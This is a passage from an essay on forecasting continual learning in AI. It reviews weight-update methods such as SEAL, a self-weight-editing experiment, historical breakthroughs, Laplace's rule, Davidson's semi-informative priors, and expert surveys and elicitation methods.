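The other route changes the model itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that simply training a model on new text teaches it surprisingly little. They gave a model of 7 billion weights short passages to learn, then asked it questions about them with the passages removed. Their method, SEAL, has the model write a list of each passage's implications and then trains it on both the passage and the list. Zweiger described the list to MIT News as a kind of study sheet.

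SEAL also teaches the model to write better study sheets. The model drafts several and trains a copy of itself on each, and each copy then takes a quiz. SEAL reinforces the draft that led to the best score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage and after training on 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
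| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own untrained study sheet | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a study sheet by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and a SEAL study sheet | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The gain is clear, but the model still missed more than half the questions on a passage it had just studied. Testing each draft took 30 to 45 seconds, and every passage came with ready-made quiz questions, which are not available in a workplace. When the researchers gave the model one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a model that designed its own format for the study sheets came close to the results of the best human-designed format but did not beat them.

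Test-time training is a more temporary form of the same idea, in which the model adjusts its weights for the problem in front of it, using the examples in the question. Zweiger and colleagues used it with a 1-billion-weight model on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. In-context learning alone solved none of the eight test puzzles. Test-time training succeeded in 20% of attempts when the model chose the settings without SEAL training, and in 72.5% (29 out of 40) after SEAL had taught it to choose them. Settings tuned by people reached 100%, but the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved with the best settings. Because the weight changes are temporary, test-time training provides the learning that continual learning requires but not the retention.

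Several groups have since worked on ways for a model to keep what it learns. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google approach that treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each updated at its own pace. Parts that change quickly can absorb new text, while slower ones hold older knowledge. The announcement's stated aim is to reduce catastrophic forgetting or even avoid it completely. The technical paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), reports that an experimental design called Hope forgot less on the tasks tested and remained competitive as a general language model, but cautions that forgetting is not solved in general. A network with limited capacity has to lose some of what it holds to make room for new information.

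*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a separate phase in which the model turns what it has learned from its input into lasting changes to its weights. It reports gains over the same model without this phase, and one of its tests involves learning to translate unfamiliar languages one after another. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses a different method. Before old text drops out of the input, the model goes over it several times and refines a small set of fast-changing weights. In models of modest size, more passes improved later reasoning about the missing text on artificial tasks and a mathematics benchmark.

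*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) addresses the decline seen in SEAL. Its training method rewards a model for absorbing new material and penalises it for forgetting earlier material. *Cortex* (2026) provides a way to measure both. It first identifies questions that a model answers better with a document in its input. After training, one score measures how much of that benefit remains without the document, and another measures how well the model has kept its other abilities. In the hardest version, new documents keep arriving and the model can never return to the old ones. Scoring successive methods this way could produce separate progress curves for two parts of the route.

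Henning argued that confident timelines are an illusion if nobody has any idea what to build. These experiments are evidence that researchers do have some idea. They can already get small models to absorb new material into their weights, and several methods reduce forgetting. The slowest part seems to be retention over hundreds or thousands of updates, followed closely by choosing what to learn when nobody supplies a quiz.

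### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues tried a more direct approach in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model could write code to change the weights and could run itself up to 20 times to test the result, but the software blocked ordinary training. At the end, the model either submitted or withdrew its edit.

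In the main experiment, the model withdrew in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, the original model was right 57.2% of the time. The three edits raised this by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, though the smallest gain could easily be chance. Two earlier sessions under a slightly different procedure produced no submission. In two more sessions, using a simpler version of the experiment, the model withdrew from one and gained 1.1 points in the other. In all, three of the 12 sessions led to a statistically significant improvement.

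The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in 48 of the model's layers. In 33.6% of its attempts, the original model repeated itself or reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. The edit reduced this to 26.1%, and accuracy rose by about the same amount. The edit therefore seems mostly to have helped the model avoid these failures rather than taught it new mathematics.

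The model's gains over the eight sessions do not accumulate, although Fan and colleagues say it only gets better. Every session began with the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one. If the same three edits had come in reverse order, the scores would have fallen each time.

They also claim that the ability emerges with scale. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion and 9-billion models broke themselves, with the 9-billion model falling from 47.5% to zero. But each of these smaller models had only one session on its own weights, and the 27-billion model also ended with no improvement in its only session with the same limit on answer length.

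The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a report from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November. It also describes an earlier experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit also stopped the smaller model from repeating itself endlessly, and Astra could not improve another small model that rarely had this problem. Direct editing has therefore worked on a fault that is easy to diagnose, but nobody has shown that it can store a month of experience.

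### What a list of routes leaves out

Parts that work separately may not work together. SEAL can add a passage to a model's weights, but each new passage causes it to lose some of the earlier ones. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer with random noise, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. When the undamaged model tried to repair this copy, it correctly found the faulty block of weights and limited its extreme values, but it also did the same to 19 undamaged blocks. Accuracy recovered to 33%. Changing only the faulty block would have brought it to 55%, close to the original 58.5%. A forecaster who knew only that each part of a system was improving would miss this kind of interference.

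The most important obstacle can also be one that is not on the list. Both routes above concern whether a system can learn, not whether a company would be willing to release it. A developer cannot know what users will write, so it cannot fully control how a model that learns from them will change. In a small survey of AI safety researchers, one respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread continual learners within three years. The same person would have given 65% for working prototypes held back by problems such as cost, reliability or security.

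Leaving a route off the list can also make a forecast too pessimistic, because that route may produce the capability first. The forecasters Erdil criticises made this mistake by considering only the kinds of AI they could already see. A list written in October 2025 might well have left out models that edit their own weights by reasoning, which Fan and colleagues believe nobody had demonstrated before.

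A forecaster can allow for all of this, but doing so takes more guesswork. The invented routes from the start of the section had chances of 51% and 30%. If each has a 70% chance that its parts will combine and no hidden obstacle will stop it, those chances fall to 36% and 21%. Adding a 10% chance for some unlisted route gives a total of 54%, compared with 66% before. If the 70% were 40%, the total would be 37%. Studying the parts more closely will not settle whether 70% or 40% is right, because that figure allows for whatever the list of parts has missed.

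## What past stalls say about the odds of a breakthrough

A forecaster can also use history to account for routes to a breakthrough that a list leaves out. The forecaster collects past problems that nobody could solve for years, called a reference class, and counts how many were solved soon afterwards. The share solved is the base rate. The main difficulty is deciding which problems belong in the reference class.

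### Stalls that ended suddenly

In 2019 François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and by June 2024 the record had risen only to about 33%. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

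OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and had included some of the public puzzles in its training. A prize fund of over $1 million, announced in June 2024, had also attracted new competitors, and the best of them reached 55.5% by November. Ryan Greenblatt anticipated some of this progress, writing in June 2024 that the next generation of models would probably do substantially better. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a public set. He based his forecast on what an existing model could do with more attempts, since the models' own scores had barely moved.

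Protein structure prediction stalled for longer. Since 1994, teams have competed every two years to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100 by how much of the protein chain they place close to its true position. For the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, the winning team's median score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

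A finer measure, the precision of predicted contacts between parts of a protein, had started to rise earlier. When two parts touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so biologists can infer contacts by comparing related proteins from many species. As databases grew and biologists began using neural networks for the comparison, the average precision of the best contact predictions rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. A forecaster who followed this measure had good reason to expect better structure predictions, but not to predict a breakthrough in 2020 specifically. John Moult, who co-founded the competition, said after AlphaFold 2's result that he had wondered whether the field would ever succeed.

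The third case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2015 DeepMind described a system that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and did about as well as a professional games tester on many of them. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, while the tester scored 4,367. The player has to climb ladders, cross a gap and avoid a skull before earning any points, so a program that starts by pressing buttons at random has nothing to learn from.

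Researchers understood this obstacle well and removed it by rewarding programs for exploring. In 2016 a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens raised the average score to about 3,400. In October 2018 a different bonus raised it to about 8,000. A month later, a program called Go-Explore, which returns to promising places before exploring further, averaged over 43,000.

The forecast in this case was too cautious. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of about nine years for AI to beat professional testers at every Atari game without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set in 2020, about five years earlier than estimated.

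Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than in any of these cases. The test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions and penalises it for taking more actions than people need. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the same standard harness. (Astra reached 99.9% on another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.) In March 2026 a forecaster had no curve for ARC-AGI-3, but could have looked at its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best scores had risen from low single digits to over 50% between March and December 2025.

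### The stalls that nobody talks about

These stalls are famous because they ended, but others have not. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and no fusion plant sells electricity. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misidentify it, and there is still no general defence. A stall can also outlast the civilisation in which it began. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts that the Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

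Selective memory can greatly distort a base rate. Suppose scores on 100 benchmarks had been flat for five years, and 20 of the benchmarks had a breakthrough in the next five. The true base rate is 20%. A forecaster who remembers 90% of the breakthroughs but only 10% of the continuing stalls will list 18 breakthroughs and eight stalls, which suggests a base rate of 69%. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to list every problem that was stalled on some past date, regardless of what happened next, and follow them all for the same period.

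Mathematics comes closest to having such a list, because people record when they pose a conjecture. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* analyses conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using a list from 2014 with updates from 2020. It uses the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a statistical method that can include conjectures that are still open. A conjecture posed in 1900 and still open in 2020 counts as having survived for at least 120 years.

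The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which implies about a 6% chance that an open conjecture will be solved in any given decade. On such a curve, that chance doesn't depend on how long the conjecture has been open. Bergal warns of biases in both directions. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, but especially hard conjectures may also be more likely to become notable.

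The list predates the arrival of AI in research mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. On the old half-life, each had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in 2026. These two conspicuous successes show that a base rate can stop applying when something new starts working on the problems, but they can't establish a new rate. The base rate for continual learning could also stop applying if AI takes over much of the research.

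### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often technologies improve far faster than their past trends suggest. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The study calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

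The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. The table shows how many jumps of more than ten years they found.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All over ten years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| Large | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Sixty-three events produced the 88 discontinuities, because one event can affect several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

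This study gives very different base rates per trend and per decade. Nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, but many of the trends cover centuries. On average, a trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They started from about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They therefore treat their rates as a loose upper bound.

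Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of more than ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition around the time of AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, though the study had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

The size of a jump depends heavily on what people measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the past trend in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size also depends on which curve people fit to past progress. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

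The results for ARC-AGI-1 are similarly mixed. Language models had gained five points in four years, and at that pace they would have needed about 56 more years to reach o3's 75.7%. The competition record had risen from about 20% to 33% over the same period, a pace that would have reached o3's score in only about 13 more years. (The two series used slightly different sets of hidden puzzles.) A capability that has always scored zero has a past rate of progress of zero, and at that rate it would never improve. The study therefore can't directly measure how often such a capability starts to improve.

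Grace's account of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps is more useful because it looks at why they happened. Some came from new science. Explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years before nuclear weapons made them more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight. The accepted theory of superconductivity seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, until a new family of materials superconducted above 90 kelvin in 1987. Other jumps depended on someone wanting the result. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, whereas the previous record Grace found was about one mile. Such a gun may have been feasible for years, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, so there had been little reason to build one.

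At least one jump was predictable. Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so to cross the ocean it must start out at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane at the time. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than plane speeds, but rockets did not count towards the transatlantic record until they could make the crossing. The record then jumped by about 500 years of progress at once. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast this. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, followed the same pattern, because planes had been getting faster for years before they had the range to compete with ships.

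Continual learning could follow this pattern if one missing part, such as retention over many updates, is holding back others that are already improving. The test for long-term memory storage would show no progress until that part crossed its threshold. Tracking each part would then give a better forecast than averaging past jumps in technologies such as bridges, guns and pyramids.

### Counting failures

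Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a problem except how many attempts have failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases, which he illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every attempt, or trial, has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After n failures, the next trial has a 1 in n + 2 chance of succeeding. To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, the forecaster multiplies

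(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so

chance of success within m more trials = m/(n + m + 1)

Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, there have been 37 failures by 2026. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a solution within the next ten years is then 10/48, or about 21%.

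Years may be a poor unit for counting trials, since far more people work on the problem now than in 1989. Suppose instead that a trial is a fixed amount of research effort, and that total effort to date doubles every three years. In ten years the total would be about ten times today's, so the coming decade would contain about nine times all past effort. If past effort was 1,000 units, n is 1,000 and m is about 9,000, and the rule gives about a 90% chance of a breakthrough in that decade.

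The first and second answers differ only in what counts as a trial; the forecaster has learned nothing new about continual learning. The starting date can matter as much. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only in 2023, with large language models, would count three failed years and get a 71% chance of success in the next ten. Both decisions implicitly involve choosing a reference class, which determines which past efforts count as attempts at the same thing.

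Applying the rule to earlier decades tests the 90% figure. If effort has always doubled every three years, each decade has contained about nine times as much effort as all the years before it, so the rule would also have given a 90% chance of a solution within ten years in both 2006 and 2016. Neither decade produced one, at least on the strict definition, in which a model updates its weights and keeps what it knew. If the rule were right, the chance of two such failures would have been about 1 in 100. The version that counts years instead of effort would have given 36% and then 26%, which makes the two failures much less surprising.

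Astral Codex Ten uses almost the same calculation in its rule of thumb that an unexplained trend will last about as long again as it already has. The rule gives a 37-year stall a 10/47, or 21%, chance of ending within ten years. In the essay's example, a visitor who knows only that one geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago and another ten minutes ago should expect only the second to erupt in the next hour. The rule is therefore a reason to expect a long stall to continue, just as it is a reason to expect continued progress in AI.

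### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tries to make these choices less arbitrary. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is the probability a forecaster assigns before considering the detailed evidence. Davidson's is semi-informative because he bases it on common sense and the history of technology but ignores how close current systems seem to be to AGI.

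He first objects that Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Applied at the founding of AI research in 1956, with one trial per year, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Using monthly trials raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, so the starting probability should be much lower.

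Davidson's version has four inputs. Two are familiar, the definition of a trial and the date when the count begins. The third is the first-trial probability, 1/N, which says how easy the problem looked before anyone tried. The fourth, v, is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how strongly the forecaster holds that first opinion. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

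1/(N + n/v)

Suppose N is 100 and there have been 50 failures. The chance of success on the next trial falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150 if v is 1, to 1 in 600 if v is 0.1, and only to 1 in 105 if v is 10. Davidson finds the 1 in 150 result the most reasonable and mostly uses v = 1. The formula for m further trials then becomes m/(N + n + m − 1), and setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

To choose N, he asks what several reference classes suggest about AGI.

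| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability (per year) | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
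| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowers his conservative estimate to allow for selection bias. He uses the third class to check against overconfidence. If the method gave a high chance to every great technology somebody is pursuing, it would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone should expect. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and says that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

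The next table shows how much this input matters. The middle column gives Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 years without success and 16 more to come. The last column applies the same formula to catastrophic forgetting, with 37 years without success and ten more to come.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Catastrophic forgetting solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 21% |
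| 1/50 | 12% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Catastrophic forgetting is a narrower problem than AGI, so a forecaster should probably use one of the higher rows. A first-trial probability of 1/50 implies that in 1989 there was an even chance of a solution within 49 years, which seems reasonable for a well-defined problem in an active field. It gives a 10% chance of a solution in the next decade, about half of what Laplace's rule gives.

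The table also shows why a long record of failure is weaker evidence than it seems. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the 37 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 337, because someone who always expected the problem to take centuries should not be surprised that it has taken decades. Davidson concludes that a very low probability of AGI by 2036 must come mainly from an initial belief that AGI is extremely difficult.

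He also rejects the definition of a trial that produced the 90%. If each trial is a fixed amount of effort and effort grows exponentially, most of the probability falls within a period of about 20 years, which he considers far too confident. He instead counts each 1% increase in total effort as a trial, arguing that ideas get harder to find and that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

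This change removes most of the gap in the worked example. Effort that doubles every three years produces the same number of 1% increases every year, so Laplace's rule again gives about 21%. Growing effort raises the estimate only if the growth speeds up. If total effort had doubled every six years since 1989 and now began to double every three, the chance of a breakthrough in the next decade would be about 35%.

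Davidson applies the same idea to AI as a whole. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts calendar years, 8% when he counts increases in researcher-years, and 15% when he counts increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system. The researcher-year estimate is higher than the calendar-year one because AI research has been growing faster than research in general. The range is much narrower in percentage points than under Laplace's rule, where the definition of a trial alone could move the answer from 14% to 71%, but the highest estimate is still almost four times the lowest.

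He takes a weighted average of these versions, reducing the weight of any that assigned a low probability to there being no AGI by 2020. If one version gave that outcome a 50% chance and another gave it 25%, equal starting weights would become two thirds and one third. He also starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. The result is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% for other inputs he finds plausible.

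### What the count leaves out

Davidson's method deliberately ignores how close researchers are to AGI and how quickly they are getting closer, which he admits some people consider the most important evidence. Applied to continual learning, it counts a year when small models began to absorb new passages into their weights as a failure, just like a year when nobody tried. The method also handles small changes in the definition of success poorly. A forecaster's sense of how hard "continual learning" looked in 1989 probably won't distinguish between remembering a phone number for two days and improving at a job for six months. Someone who accepts notes and long inputs as continual learning would say that the first successes have already happened, so a count of unbroken failures no longer applies.

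Another objection is that research is not a series of separate attempts with a constant chance of success. AGI had almost no chance of arriving in 1957 because too much else had to come first. Davidson tested this objection with a model that requires ten steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about 50 years its estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. This agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. A forecaster who could show that nine were complete, or only two, would have good reason to depart from both models' estimates.

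A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin tossed thousands of times and a coin never tossed may both have a 50% chance of heads, but ten tails in a row should change the estimate only for the second. The number of virtual successes partly captures this difference, but a report that gives only the final percentage leaves it out.

Some of Davidson's inputs are already out of date. His conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. If trials are counted in computing power, they are happening much earlier than in that scenario, which raises the odds of AGI by 2036. The lack of AGI so far lowers them. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036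 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. By his demanding definition it had not arrived, so his original inputs would now give roughly 4.6%.

Astral Codex Ten recommends using a rule like Laplace's only when nobody understands the process. An epidemic is easier to forecast from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it than from how long the outbreak has lasted. Continual learning is between these two cases, since researchers understand parts of the problem but can't calculate when they will solve it.

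A forecaster can start with the base rate and adjust it for what researchers know about the mechanism. Suppose the recent results on updating weights are four times as likely in a world where someone solves the problem within ten years as in a world where nobody does. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by four, which raises a 3% chance to 11%, a 10% chance to 31%, and a 21% chance to 51%. The factor of four is a judgement, and a factor of two would give 6%, 18% and 34%.

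## Asking experts and forecasters

The factor of four that raised a 10% base rate to 31% was a judgement about how much weight to give recent research. Forecasters may improve on such judgements by asking people who know the research better. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this, and it can be used without a progress curve. But when a capability has never appeared, forecasters have no past results to help them judge which experts to trust.

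### From opinions to a forecast

An organiser first defines the event and its resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether it has happened. "AI will learn on the job by 2029" is too vague, because one judge might accept a coding agent that keeps good notes while another might insist on changes to the model's weights. A usable question specifies the test, the required score, the deadline and the judge.

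The organiser then asks for the probability that the event will happen by a certain date, or for the date by which that probability reaches some level, usually 50%. Asking for the 10% and 90% dates as well is useful because two people who give the same 50% date can disagree about the chance that the event happens much earlier.

Organisers can combine the answers in several ways. If one expert gives 10% and another 80%, the plain average is 45%, while averaging their log-odds gives 40%. For larger groups, organisers often report the median, which a few extreme answers can't move very far.

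Once the deadline passes, the organiser can score each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. People who expect to be scored this way do best by reporting what they believe. With enough scored forecasts, the organiser can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

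### Rounds, weights and markets

A survey is the cheapest method. Sarma and colleagues say that surveys reach people with direct knowledge of the technical problems and, if repeated, record how those people react to events. They also warn that a survey of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. When there is no trend, a survey can draw on knowledge that isn't public, such as unpublished results and failed attempts inside companies. But most surveys collect only numerical forecasts, without the reasons behind them.

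The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects both estimates and arguments. Experts answer separately and anonymously. A moderator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and reduces the influence of famous participants. In a Delphi study of continual learning, the moderator might discover after one round that an expert who answered 70% was thinking of a system that keeps notes in files, while an expert who answered 15% was thinking of one that updates its weights. The moderator could then split the question in two, and any remaining gap would reflect a real disagreement about the future. However, experts may move towards the middle simply because it feels safer.

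Discussion doesn't always lead to agreement, though. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions). The two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give some experts more weight than others. He first asks them "seed" questions from their own field, to which he knows the answers and they don't. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the high one. Each expert's weight is then

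weight = calibration score × information score

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges.

Suppose there are 20 seed questions. A calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about 18 times. Anna's contain it 16 times, with two misses on each side, and her calibration score is about 0.62. Boris gives narrow ranges that contain the truth only ten times, with five misses on each side, and his score is about 0.00014. (For both experts, the answers inside the ranges are split evenly around the middle value.) Even if Boris's information score were three times as high as Anna's, her weight would be about 1,500 times his. In practice, Cooke's method usually drops experts with a calibration score as low as Boris's.

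Performance weighting is attractive when experts disagree as much as they do about continual learning. Researchers could write the seed questions now, for example by asking experts to predict the next model's gain on one of the 2026 benchmarks before the testers publish it. But experts who predict short-term gains well may be no better than anyone else at predicting when a breakthrough will happen.

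Forecasting platforms let people update their answers on the day a new result comes out. Metaculus collects and scores forecasts from a large community. Manifold runs prediction markets, where a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might trade at 40 cents, implying a chance of about 40%. Sarma's group says Metaculus's combined forecasts have been well calibrated on the questions resolved so far.

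Markets have trouble pricing distant events, partly because traders must tie up their money until the question resolves. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents and resolves in ten years, and a trader is sure the event has a 60% chance of happening. Buying the contract gives an expected return of 20%, which is only about 1.8% a year. The trader could easily earn more elsewhere, so the price may stay wrong. Sarma's group add that people with a stake in the AI industry may want to influence the price, and that a wealthy trader can easily move a market where few others are trading.

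### What a change of wording can do

AI Impacts, which ran the study of technological jumps, also ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two dates ought to be close, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so the time employers would need to adopt the machines can't be the main reason for the later date, though Sarma and colleagues give it as a partial one. Perhaps respondents think of different things when they read about "tasks" than when they imagine a world without human surgeons or lorry drivers.

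Sarma's group describe the 2047 milestone in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. They also report that framing the same definition differently can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

The estimates also change quickly. The 2022 survey's medians were 2060 for human-level performance and 2164 for the full automation of labour, and they moved 13 and 48 years closer in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, so some revision was reasonable, but the full-automation estimate can't have rested on much evidence if it moved 48 years in one year. An older analysis of AI predictions found that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the prediction, though it used a limited set of predictions.

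Forecasting platforms need criteria they can check, which usually makes the target narrower and easier to reach. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By July 2026, the median for its question on the "first general AI system" was October 2032. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in spring 2026, the median expert gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of the 18-year gap must come from the difference between the questions, but nobody can tell how much without asking the same people both.

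### Nine researchers on continual learning

A 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers for numerical estimates about continual learning. Ten people responded, and the organisers reported the answers of nine. They included researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and several students. Every question was optional, so some have only six or seven answers. The organisers describe the survey as fairly low-effort.

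Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. Four of six put the chance that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners above 50%, and three of those put it above 70%. The organisers defined transformative AI as AI that can do, on its own, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

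A five-to-two split is weak evidence of a majority, because seven coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. If the seven had been a random sample of AI safety researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole field below 50% would run from 29% to 96%. The field's median answer would have a 98% chance of lying between the lowest and highest of the seven, but that range covers 70 percentage points. The sample also wasn't random. The respondents had agreed to comment on excerpts from the organisers' writing about continual learning, which may have influenced their answers.

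The survey is better evidence that experts disagree about when continual learning will arrive. If most researchers in the field held similar views, seven of them would be unlikely to give answers so far apart. Anyone who claims that experts agree it will arrive soon, or that they agree it is far off, has to explain why these answers differ so much.

Some of the disagreement was about the survey's definition, which was close to the three conditions set by Subramani and colleagues. In two comments, respondents objected that it seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skills for itself. One respondent considered it too loose to forecast at all. The respondent who gave 40% for widespread agents gave 65% for working prototypes, so one word in a question can change a forecast considerably. Another respondent expected continual learning to take 10 to 15 years.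 A second, Delphi-style round with separate questions for notes, weights, prototypes and widespread use would show how much disagreement remained.

### Public forecasts and their deadlines

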